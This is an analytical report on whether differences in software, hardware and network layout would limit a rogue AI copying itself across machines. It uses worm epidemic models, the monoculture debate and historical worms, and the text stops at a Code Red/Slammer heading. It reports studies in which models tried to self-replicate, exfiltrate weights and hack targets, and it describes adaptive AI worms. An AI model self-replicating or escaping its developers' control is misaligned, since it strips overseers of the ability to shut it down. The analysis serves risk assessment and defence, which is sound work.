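# Whether differences between computers and networks would limit a rogue AI's ability to copy itself

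## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Rogue replication is a scenario in which an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developers do not control, and those copies make more copies. It is one route to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A developer can shut down a model that runs in its own data centre, but stopping one that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' machines requires finding and disabling every copy.

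The world's computers run different operating systems and programs, contain different processors, and sit on networks that different people design and maintain. Most lack the specialised chips that large AI models run on. This variety, or heterogeneity, might stop a rogue AI from spreading, or it might only slow the spread or limit its extent, which would be much weaker protection.

A rogue AI, as the term is used here, acts against its developers' intentions and under no person's control. A self-copying AI program launched by a criminal is not rogue, at least while the criminal controls it. But it would face the same machines and obstacles as a rogue AI, so evidence about one case bears on the other. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, whether a system tries to replicate, from capability, whether it succeeds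 if it tries. Differences between computers and networks bear on capability, but propensity also matters. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, after the experimenters had given them access to a cluster of machines.

### What a copy of an AI model consists of

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training the model on data. Running the trained model to get output is called inference, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can do it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests.

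A model's weights cannot run without other software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a "complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision, and lists three things the agent must copy: the weights, the application code and the runtime environment. The application code is the ordinary program around the model that lets it issue commands and keep notes. The runtime environment is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Replication can continue only if all three work on the new machine and the new copy can repeat the process.

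A model's size is the main practical difficulty. Engineers measure it in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, nearly all of which are weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, while small open-weight ones may have a few billion. Each parameter takes up half a byte to two bytes in common formats. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5,000 gigabytes of memory, and 4 billion take up 4 gigabytes.

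Large models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, distinguishes GPUs from ordinary processors by their ability to perform many calculations at once. The data-centre GPUs that Air and colleagues used hold 80 gigabytes each, so a 5,000-gigabyte model would need more than sixty of them linked together, not counting working memory. The four-gigabyte model would fit on many laptops. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic more slowly, which is why *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, says that expensive accelerators "aren't strictly necessary".

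In computer security, a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, usually by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder in. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines under common control. An operator can build a botnet with a worm or by other means, such as tricking people into installing malicious software. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm that spreads an AI model must also deliver the model's weights to each victim, unless the new copy downloads them from a public site.

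### Three kinds of difference and four conditions

Differences in software and configuration include the operating system, the installed programs and their versions, and settings such as passwords. Differences in hardware include the type of processor, the amount of memory and the presence of an accelerator. Differences in network layout and administration include which machines can exchange messages, who manages them, how quickly those managers install patches and whether anyone monitors the machines. Two identical laptops running the same software can still differ greatly in network and administration if one is behind a hospital's firewall with a security team on call and the other is in a spare bedroom.

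Researchers usually break replication down by what the AI must do. The RepliBench tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cover four abilities: obtaining the weights, deploying onto new systems, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those systems. To assess the effect of differences between computers and networks, it helps to ask instead what must be true of the target machine. The AI must be able to reach and enter the machine, the machine must be able to run the model, and the copy must survive there.

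Reach depends almost entirely on network layout. A machine is safe, no matter how many flaws it has, if there is no path to it from any infected machine.

The usual argument about diversity applies to entry, which depends mostly on software and configuration. One method of entry can work on most machines in a monoculture, a population so alike that a single flaw exposes most of it, but on only some machines in a mixed population. A company can undo this protection by using one administrator password on all its servers, because an intruder who learns the password can use it on all of them, whatever operating systems they run.

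Whether a machine can run the model depends chiefly on its hardware, especially its memory, but the runtime environment must also suit the chip. The machines that matter most may also have the most uniform software, since the USCC glossary describes Nvidia's software platform as the de facto standard for AI training and inference. A worm can also use machines that cannot run the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on an isolated network in which weak devices held the worm's program and sent their queries to a hijacked machine with a GPU. The number of infected machines can therefore be much larger than the number running a model.

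A copy of the AI has to survive long enough to make another, and whether it does depends most on how the machine is administered. The owner may delete the copy first, either by wiping the machine or after noticing that it has become unusually slow.

A machine must meet every condition, so the fractions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can reach half of all machines, enter a tenth of those, run on one in fifty of the machines it enters, and survive on half of the remainder. Then one machine in 2,000 can host a lasting copy. Even that small fraction of a billion machines is 500,000. Multiplying assumes that the conditions are independent, which they surely are not. Machines with accelerators tend to be grouped in data centres, run similar software and have professional staff. The similarity would push the true number up and the staff would push it down, and it is not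 obvious which effect is larger.

### Stopping, slowing and capping

An outbreak dies out if its reproduction number, the average number of machines each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it, is below one. Say an infected machine tries to infect fifty others before its owner cleans it. If 4% of them are suitable, it produces two new infections on average and the outbreak grows. If 1% are suitable, it produces half an infection on average and the outbreak dies out. So variety among machines can stop a worm, but only if people also clean infected machines. If nobody does, an infected machine keeps trying until it finds a suitable target, and a scarcity of targets only slows the worm.

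Slowing the spread means lengthening the doubling time, which is how long the number of infected machines takes to double early in an outbreak. Starting from one machine, a program that doubles every day reaches 100,000 machines in about 17 days, while one that doubles every four days takes about 66. These figures leave out the levelling-off as targets run out, which the growth equations capture. The extra seven weeks are worth very little unless defenders use them. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on a small model to have a doubling time of days and no central point at which to shut it down.

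A cap is a limit on an outbreak's final size. It is set by the susceptible population, which is the set of machines that a given program can reach, enter and run on. If only 10,000 machines qualify, the outbreak cannot grow past 10,000, and if it starts from one machine and doubles daily, it reaches that limit within two weeks. An outbreak can therefore be fast but small, or slow but eventually very large. In practice, a small susceptible population often slows the spread as well, because a program that searches blindly wastes more of its attempts.

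One can also cap total computing power rather than the number of machines, and many machines may together have little computing power. Nolan describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers had to combine fifteen cheap television boxes to run one copy of a small model, slowly. At that rate, 150,000 hijacked boxes would run 10,000 slow copies. The harm those copies could do depends on the model as well as their number. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that some systems might spread widely while still being far from capable of large-scale harm.

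### Which model copies what

The obstacles to replication look quite different depending on the size of the model that carries it out and the size of the model it installs, and much confusion comes from treating all cases alike.

To copy itself, a large model must move thousands of gigabytes and find dozens of linked accelerators at the other end. If its weights are secret, it must first get them out of its developer's systems, which is called self-exfiltration. Scarce hardware is a serious obstacle for a model of this size. Nolan notes that such models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. *The Closing Window*, however, calls frontier models relatively small and judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous one could run on an unmonitored cluster. Both can be true, because a developer can monitor its own data centre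 but not accelerators that belong to someone else.

A large model can also install a smaller one. Air and colleagues tested this because the closed models in their study had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them an open-weight model to install instead. The best closed model succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, against deliberately vulnerable targets. This approach uses the large model's skill for the break-in, but the target's hardware only has to run the small model. It is not strictly self-replication, because the installed model is a different and usually weaker system. After that, either the small model continues alone with its lesser skill, or the large model keeps doing every installation, in which case whoever hosts the large model can still cut it off.

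A small open-weight model can copy itself without stealing its weights and has far less data to transfer than a large model, but it is less competent. Zhou and Freeman found in October 2026 that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expected this gap to close by the end of the year. Air and colleagues had already seen a 27-billion-parameter model complete the whole sequence in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse, though it ran on a data-centre accelerator and faced easy targets. A count of the world's accelerators is therefore strong evidence only about large models, and an experiment with television boxes is strong evidence only about small ones.

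A rogue AI could also rent machines instead of breaking into them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, describes a hypothetical agent that earns cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws for rewards and spends it on computing power. A paying customer can choose the hardware and install whatever software the model needs, so differences between computers would hardly limit renting, even if they make hijacking harder. The limits are money, the provider's checks on its customers and its willingness to close an account.

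### Why adaptation might change the answer

Most of what people know about how diversity affects spread comes from worms with fixed methods. Guan and colleagues point out that each such worm, even one with several ways in, relied on a finite set of flaws that its designer had chosen beforehand, and that patching those flaws was enough to interrupt it. Diversity blocks this kind of worm because a machine without the right flaw is immune and stays immune.

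An AI program could instead examine each target and work out a method for it. Guan and colleagues call this generated logic, as opposed to encoded logic. An unfamiliar machine would then take time and computation to work out, and the attempt might fail, but the program could try another method. Diversity might help the program in some cases, because a network with ten kinds of device has ten sets of flaws, and an intruder who can use any of them needs only one to get a foothold.

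The ability to adapt makes entry easier, but it also makes the hardware requirement stricter. A conventional worm needs very little from the machine it lands on, while a program that reasons about its targets needs a machine able to run the model, or a connection to one. Definitions alone can't show which effect is larger, and the answer presumably differs between a 5-trillion-parameter model and one that fits on a laptop.

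The question is whether differences in software, hardware and network layout still stop, slow or cap the spread of a program that can adapt to each machine it meets. If differences in software still stop such a program, it should stall on a mixed network once it has infected the machines that share its first victim's flaws. If they only slow it, it should keep spreading from one kind of machine to another, though more slowly than if every machine ran the same software, until it runs short of machines that it can reach and that can run its model.

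## What mathematical models say about diversity and spread

The equations that describe how a worm spreads come from the study of disease. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network science, notes that Kephart and White extended them to computer viruses in 1991. The equations are simple enough to work through by hand, and can be used to calculate how much a given amount of variety among machines would slow or shrink an outbreak.

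### Growth when nobody cleans up

Let i be the fraction of susceptible machines that a worm has infected, so that i runs from 0 to 1. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the very start, when almost every susceptible machine is still clean. Later on, some attempts land on machines that already carry the worm, and only a fraction 1 − i of the attempts that would once have worked still produce a new infection. Each infected machine then adds K·(1 − i) new ones per hour. Multiplying by the infected fraction gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

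di/dt = K·i·(1 − i)

Here t is time in hours and di/dt is the rate at which the infected fraction rises. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/K (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Near the end, 1 − i approaches zero and growth stops for lack of targets. The result is an S-shaped curve:

i = 1 / (1 + e^(−K·(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half of the susceptible machines are infected.

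*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this curve to the spread of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The data were hourly counts of probes arriving at one organisation, which rise in proportion to the number of infected machines worldwide. The curve matched the data well with K at about 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/1.8 = 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes. The fitted curve climbs from 10% to 90% of the susceptible machines in under two and a half hours.

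K is the product of c, the number of attempts an infected machine makes per hour, and s, the chance that an attempt lands on a susceptible machine. Diversity lowers s. Code Red chose its targets at random, so if only a fifth as many machines had been susceptible, it would have found them a fifth as often. K would have been 0.36, the doubling time about 1.9 hours, and the final number of infected machines a fifth as large. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 machines are susceptible and the worm starts from one. It reaches half of them in 6.4 hours. With 20,000 susceptible machines, it needs 27.5 hours to reach half. This gives defenders 21 more hours and spares 80,000 machines, but the worm still eventually infects all 20,000 susceptible ones.

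Code Red provides a rough check on the claim that K rises and falls with the number of susceptible machines. The worm switched itself off after its first day and started again on 1 August with the same code, but this time K was about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues concluded that a little under 40% of the originally vulnerable servers were still vulnerable because owners had patched the rest. They inferred this from the model and did not count the servers independently, so the result shows little more than that the model is consistent with what happened.

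The model assumes that any machine can try to infect any other, that all infected machines work at the same speed, and that nobody patches or cleans anything during the outbreak. These assumptions are roughly accurate for one day of a worm that guesses addresses at random, but the last one is clearly false for an outbreak lasting weeks.

### Cleaning and the threshold

Suppose that owners clean a fraction μ of the infected machines every hour, so that a machine stays infected for 1/μ hours on average. The equation gains a term:

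di/dt = K·i·(1 − i) − μ·i

At the start, the outbreak grows at the rate K − μ, so it can grow only if K is larger than μ. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), a long review of such models, gives the same condition as R₀ > 1. Here R₀ = K/μ is the basic reproduction number, which is the reproduction number when all the other machines are still clean.

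The same amount of diversity helps much more against a program that spreads slowly than against one that spreads fast. To get R₀ below 1 for Code Red, owners would have had to clean infected machines within 33 minutes on average, or within 2 hours and 47 minutes if a fifth as many machines had been susceptible. Hardly any organisation could have managed either. If a program takes four days to infect its next machine, the number of infected machines doubles in just under three days, which is in the range that Zhou and Freeman expect for a replicator built on a small model. Owners would then have to clean infected machines within four days on average, or within twenty days if diversity cut the number of susceptible machines to a fifth. Many ordinary IT departments could meet the twenty-day limit, provided that they notice the infection at all.

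The outcome also depends on whether owners fix the flaw when they clean a machine. The equation above assumes that they don't, so the worm can infect the machine again and the infected fraction settles at 1 − 1/R₀. If owners also patch the flaw, each machine can be infected only once and the outbreak always dies out, after reaching a fraction r of the susceptible machines that satisfies r = 1 − e^(−R₀·r). With R₀ at 6, r is over 99%. If the susceptible share is cut to a fifth, R₀ falls to 1.2 and r to 31%, so the worm reaches about 6% of the original population. Without cleaning, the same cut would have reduced the final size only to 20%. Diversity and cleaning reinforce each other, and near the threshold a modest change in either has a large effect.

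An R₀ above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that an infection can die out by chance while only a few machines carry it. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that an outbreak from a single machine dies out is 1/R₀, or 83% when R₀ is 1.2. But an AI system trying to spread could start more than once, and the chance that ten separate starts would all die out is about 16%.

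R₀ also describes only the start of an outbreak. As the worm uses up its targets, each infected machine causes fewer new infections, and growth slows well before every target is gone. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this in a population of AI agents that infected one another through material they shared. The reproduction number fell below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrank, and cumulative infections grew roughly linearly. A few agents caused most of the infections, so the average reproduction number hid large differences between agents. The result supports the prediction that growth slows, but it is little evidence of how fast a self-copying AI would spread, because the agents were already running and no infection required installing a model on a new machine.

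### When success varies by platform

So far a machine has been either susceptible or immune. An adaptable program may instead do well against some platforms (here, kinds of operating system and software) and poorly against others. *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (2014) models this by giving each type of device its own infection rate, which can be zero. If the program picks targets at random, the calculation is short. An attempt meets platform 1 with a probability equal to that platform's share of all machines, p₁, and then succeeds with probability q₁. Adding up over all the platforms gives the effective susceptible share:

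s = p₁·q₁ + p₂·q₂ + … + pₙ·qₙ

This s takes the place of the earlier one, so K = c·s and R₀ = c·s/μ.

The table uses invented success rates to compare three programs in two hypothetical worlds. In one world, every machine runs platform A. In the other, the machines are split equally among five platforms, A to E.

| Program | Success on A | Success on each of B to E | s if all machines run A | s with five equal platforms |
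|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on one platform only | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Better on A, moderate elsewhere | 40% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Equally good everywhere | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Diversity cuts the one-platform program's effective share by 80%, which makes its doubling time five times as long. It cuts the second program's share by 30%, which lengthens the doubling time by a factor of about 1.4, and it does not affect the third. The one-platform program therefore goes from having by far the highest share in the uniform world to having the lowest in the mixed world.

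But K also depends on c, the rate of attempts. A conventional worm can make many attempts per second because each is a fixed sequence of steps. A program that studies its target before deciding what to do might need minutes or hours for each attempt. If the second program in the table made a thousandth as many attempts as the first, it would spread several hundred times more slowly even in the mixed world. Adaptability raises s but lowers c, and nobody can use the formula to tell which effect matters more until both have been measured.

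The success rates are also ambiguous in a way that determines whether diversity caps an outbreak or only delays it. A 25% success rate on platform B might mean that a quarter of B machines have a flaw the program can use and the rest are safe, in which case the outbreak on B stops at a quarter. Or it might mean that every B machine is vulnerable but three in four attempts fail, perhaps because the program makes mistakes, in which case it can try again. Even at 5% per attempt, a program that makes twenty independent attempts on the same machine has a 64% chance of getting in, and fifty attempts raise that to 92%. Guan and colleagues saw something like this in their test network, where individual attempts were fragile but copies kept returning to difficult targets until one got in. Real attempts are not independent, since a machine with no flaw the program can find will withstand every attempt.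 The effect of diversity is presumably somewhere between a cap and a delay, and closer to a delay when most failures come from the program's own errors.

Uneven susceptibility also makes early growth a poor guide to an outbreak's final size. Suppose that 5% of machines are badly maintained and a program enters them with 80% success, while it enters the remaining 95% with 1% success. The effective share starts at 0.0495, and four-fifths of that comes from the badly maintained machines. Once the program has infected those machines, the share drops to 0.0095. An outbreak that began with a reproduction number of 3 then has one of about 0.6 and dies out.

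In *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach*, Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in reports from Microsoft's built-in antivirus program, which ran on over half a billion computers. They followed 139,962 strains of malware (malicious software of any kind), each of which reached more than 200 machines, over 21 months in 2017 and 2018. Most machines reported no infections, while the most frequently infected 0.6% accounted for 10% of all infections. Nearly every outbreak hit the highly susceptible machines first and then faded. Among strains that reached up to a few thousand machines, those that grew faster at first tended to reach fewer machines in the end. The median strain reached 407 machines. From the start, the few very large outbreaks mostly infected machines that other malware seldom reached.

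All of these computers ran Windows, so the differences that stopped most outbreaks must have come from configuration, network position, maintenance and how people used their machines. The data mix worms with malware that arrives by email or from websites, and the number of strains found on a machine reflects how often it was exposed to malware as well as how easily it was infected. Still, the very large number of real outbreaks in the data is evidence that computers can vary widely in susceptibility even when nearly all of them run the same operating system.

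### The argument over monocultures

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that manufacturers try to make every copy of a product identical, so an attack developed on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others. They argued mainly that diversity would make breaking into computers far more expensive, because attackers would have to craft each intrusion for a particular machine. Only sites with valuable information would then be worth attacking, and those sites could afford stronger protection.

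They proposed varying programs automatically, rather than having people buy different brands of computer. The variations would change details that legitimate users never notice but that attacks often depend on, such as the layout of memory. In a small demonstration, they modified a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) to add random padding in memory. This disrupted one known attack with a negligible effect on speed.

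AI most directly threatens the argument that diversity makes attacks more expensive, because a program that tailors its own attacks needs no scarce human labour. How much protection remains depends on how much time and computation the tailoring takes.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) turned the case against monocultures into a public controversy. Its seven authors, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. They wrote that worms such as Nimda and Slammer cascaded from machine to machine because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, which seldom hit two machines at once, but only different kinds of machine protect against a cascade, because identical spares have the same flaw. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft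 in competition cases published the report, though it stated that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In the model, a worm that works on all Windows machines and only those has an s of 0.94, and the remaining 6% of machines hardly slow it. To stop a worm that has an R₀ of 5 in a uniform population, no platform could hold more than 20% of the machines. Bradner (2004) made the same calculation informally in a column. Ten operating systems with no shared code would leave about 10% of an organisation at risk from any one attack, but the market offered three at most, so Bradner considered the warnings about monoculture accurate but irrelevant. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) put the diversity of desktop operating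 systems at 1.386 effective kinds, which means the market was about as varied as one with 1.386 equally common systems. Counting every version as unrelated to the others, which the paper acknowledges is wrong, raised the figure only to 3.971.

Critics also doubted that diversity would help even if organisations could get it. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003), a reply from a firm of industry analysts, pointed out that a company running two systems has two sets of flaws to watch for. In the model, splitting a company evenly between two platforms halves s for a worm that works on only one of them. If the extra burden on staff also doubles the time they take to clean a machine, μ halves too, and R₀ is unchanged. For a program that works on both platforms, R₀ doubles, because μ halves while s stays the same.

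The most careful reply came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University (the latter is not to be confused with Bruce Schneier). Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called the conventional view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading. Their reasoning appears in more detail in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the report of a workshop held because the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The answer, they argued, depends on what the attacker exploits:

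- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody has set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can design one configuration carefully and lock it down, whereas in a varied network some machine is almost certain to have a mistake.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, and this is the case that Geer and colleagues had in mind.
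- Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines inside an organisation's network trust one another. Diversity makes these worse, because a foothold on any one kind of machine opens the way to the rest.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of having a working method against any given platform. If a network has a single platform, there is a 10% chance that the attacker can enter every machine. If it has ten platforms with independent flaws, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the attacker can enter at least one kind. The expected share of machines entered directly is 10% in both cases. If the machines don't trust one another, diversity replaces a small risk of total loss with a large risk of a small loss, which is usually preferable. If one hijacked machine opens the way to all the others, diversity raises the risk of total loss from 10% to 65%.

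Birman and Schneider recommended a monoculture combined with automatic variation of the kind Forrest and colleagues had proposed, a version of which Microsoft had by then built into Windows Vista. They acknowledged that the protection is only probabilistic and often works by turning a break-in into a crash. They also warned that attackers would switch to technology and trust attacks once configuration mistakes became rare. The workshop lacked data on how common each type of attack was, so its advice rested largely on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common.

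Schneier himself later qualified the 2003 report. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monocultures dangerous but found the analysis flawed. He pointed out that machines with the same operating system have different firewalls, patches and settings, and that the Storm worm had hit only 1 to 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims, an effective share of at most 1% in what looked like a monoculture. He also argued that running two systems costs more money and takes more expertise, that two are "little better than one", and that a varied network is only as secure as its weakest component. That last argument is too strong as a general rule. It holds where a single foothold is enough, as in a trust attack, but a worm that can enter only the weakest tenth of the machines, and can't spread from those to the rest, still misses nine-tenths of them.

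Uniformity can help clean up an outbreak. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that identical copies of a program on many machines watch for attacks and warn one another, so that an attack on one can help protect the rest. In the model, this raises μ and reduces the number of susceptible machines before the worm arrives. Diversity weakens the scheme, because a warning about a flaw in one program is of little use to a machine running another.

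The two sides were mostly describing different terms of R₀ = c·s/μ. Geer and colleagues were right about s for an attacker with one method. Their critics looked at how diversity affects maintenance, and at attackers who can choose among several ways in. A rogue AI that can adapt to each target resembles the attackers the critics described, so the old argument for operating-system diversity applies less strongly to it than to a conventional worm.

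### Who is connected to whom

All of these calculations assume random mixing, in which every machine is equally likely to contact every other. Contact is much less even in many networks, where a mail server may communicate with thousands of machines and a home laptop with a handful.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) showed how much the pattern of connections between computers can affect the spread of a virus. The paper addressed a puzzle in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains survived for six to fourteen months on average, long after antivirus updates were available, yet they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the random-mixing model, an infection that persists at such a low level must have an R₀ only just above 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if every surviving virus did.

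Their explanation was the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, the fraction of machines with k connections falls off as a power of k, so a few hubs have very many connections. They simulated infections on such networks, with up to 8.5 million machines and an average of six connections each, and found no threshold. The virus could persist however slowly it spread, as long as the network was large enough.

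A formula from their later work explains why. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one connection, divided by the rate at which machines recover. The infection persists if λ exceeds

λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Take 1,000 machines with six connections each. The threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. Now give 990 of them four connections and the other ten 204 each. The average is still six, but the average square jumps from 36 to 432, and the threshold falls to 6/432, or about 0.014. Ten hubs in a thousand machines have made the network twelve times easier to infect, because a hub is more likely to catch the infection and also passes it on to more machines. In an infinite scale-free network the average square is infinite and the threshold is zero.

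A network with no epidemic threshold can make an infection hard to eradicate and still keep it rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula for the infected fraction in their simulated network is 2·e^(−1/(3λ)). This gives about 7% at λ = 0.1, where a uniform network would be free of infection, and about 0.25% at λ = 0.05.

Real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that, even with as few as 10,000 machines, it can be only about a tenth of the threshold in a uniform network.

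Researchers disagree about whether real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested networks from many fields and found the strongest level of evidence for a power law in only 4% of them, and the weakest in 52%. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that this test demands an unrealistically pure power law, and that scale-free networks are considerably more common if the definition allows for noise. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that where machines can be reinfected, the threshold shrinks towards zero for any power law, however steep, as long as the largest hub keeps growing with the network. Where recovery brings permanent immunity, the threshold stays above zero if the power law is steep enough. Patching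 machines, rather than only wiping them, can therefore determine whether a threshold exists.

Other assumptions look more doubtful for a self-copying AI. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani were thinking of viruses that spread by email, but a program that can try any address on the internet is not limited to anyone's contacts. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) notes that their network also stays fixed once built, whereas administrators can disconnect machines during an outbreak. Hubs are an obvious place to start, and the 2007 survey of network science mentions a model of a growing network in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection.

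The most important assumption is probably that an infected hub can attack all its neighbours at once. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues contrast this with a model in which each infected machine produces new infections at a fixed overall rate, however many connections it has. The two models behave almost identically when all machines have the same number of connections, but can differ greatly when there are hubs. An email virus resembles the first model, since sending a thousand messages takes little longer than sending one. A program that has to run a large AI model to work out each break-in is closer to the second. A hub would give it a wide choice of targets but not the computing power to attack them all, so the results for scale-free networks probably overstate how much hubs would speed up its spread.

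How much platform diversity helps also depends on network structure. In *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues simulated a scale-free network of 12,000 machines and released a worm that attacked only one platform. They raised that platform's share one percentage point at a time and counted how many machines lost their connections. The network broke apart at a 43% share when they assigned the platform to machines at random, but at about 17% when they assigned it to the best-connected machines first. They cautioned against treating these as hard numbers, since the thresholds would vary with the network and the attack.

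A platform's share of machines is thus an incomplete measure of diversity. If two platforms alternated perfectly, so that no machine had a neighbour of its own kind, a worm confined to one platform could not spread, although half of all machines would be susceptible. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) describes research that tries to approach this arrangement by assigning different software to neighbouring machines. The paper itself studies ways to rearrange the connections instead. Organisations, however, tend to buy computers in batches and put the same software on everything in a department, so a machine's neighbours are usually more like it than a random machine on the internet would be.

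## What computer worms from 1988 to 2017 reached

The equations predict that diversity will shrink an outbreak and slow any worm that finds its targets by guessing. Seven outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 test these predictions, though the evidence on the last, NotPetya, is limited. Each worm used methods of entry that its creators had chosen beforehand, so diversity should work best against programs like these.

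### How researchers count infected machines

Nobody can inspect every computer on the internet, so researchers estimate an outbreak's size from the traffic it produces. They can measure this traffic with a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes one at the University of California, San Diego, that covered about 1/256 of all addresses, so it received roughly one in 256 of the probes a worm sent to random addresses. Researchers can also use a sinkhole, a server that defenders set up to receive the messages that infected machines send to a particular domain name.

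Both instruments count addresses rather than machines. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses, so one infected computer can appear in the records several times, while an office full of computers behind one router may appear only once. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) saw two million addresses sending the Code Red worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. They concluded that address counts become unreliable over periods longer than a day. Counts from the first hours of an outbreak are therefore much better evidence of how many machines were infected than totals from weeks or months.

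### Morris: two families of machine

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began breaking into computers at American universities and laboratories. The internet then connected about 60,000 machines. There were no network telescopes (monitors of unused internet addresses) to record the worm's spread, so what is known comes from system logs, people's recollections and analysis of its code. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found that the worm could run only on Sun workstations and VAX minicomputers using versions of Berkeley Unix. Spafford, who analysed it at Purdue University, narrowed the Suns to one model line, the Sun 3. The worm carried a compiled version of itself for each of the two machine families and tried both on every machine it entered. Neither version ran on other types of machine,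 although the attempt used some computing time.

The 1988 worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, a figure Eichin and Rochlis trace to MIT. The day after the outbreak began, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 10% was, in their words, "a pure guess", and reporters applied it to the whole internet. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, wrote more cautiously of "hundreds or thousands of computers". Nobody measured a doubling time either, but the worm started at about five in the afternoon, Eastern time, and had reached Stanford, Maryland and Berkeley by eleven.

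Administrators ended the outbreak by repairing software, changing passwords and disconnecting machines. Berkeley sent out the first repair about 13 hours after the outbreak began. A programming error made the worm easier to notice. Its check for existing copies of itself often failed, so many copies ran on the same machine and slowed it down.

Eichin and Rochlis listed "Diversity is good" among the lessons of the 1988 worm. It targeted the most common operating system on the internet and the two most popular types of machine, but most machines were never in danger. The worm prioritised gateways, which connect one network to another, but MIT's gateways ran software written at the university, which the worm could not use. The infection also did not spread to other kinds of network, although gateways linked them to the internet.

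The 1988 Morris worm spread more widely within groups of similar machines. According to a Stanford report, it infected most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix computers. At MIT's Statistics Center, it entered one workstation through a guest account with a weak password, spread to every other machine there, and reinfected them faster than staff could remove it. Birman and Schneider later described this kind of spread as a trust attack.

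### Code Red and Slammer: speed depends on the attempts

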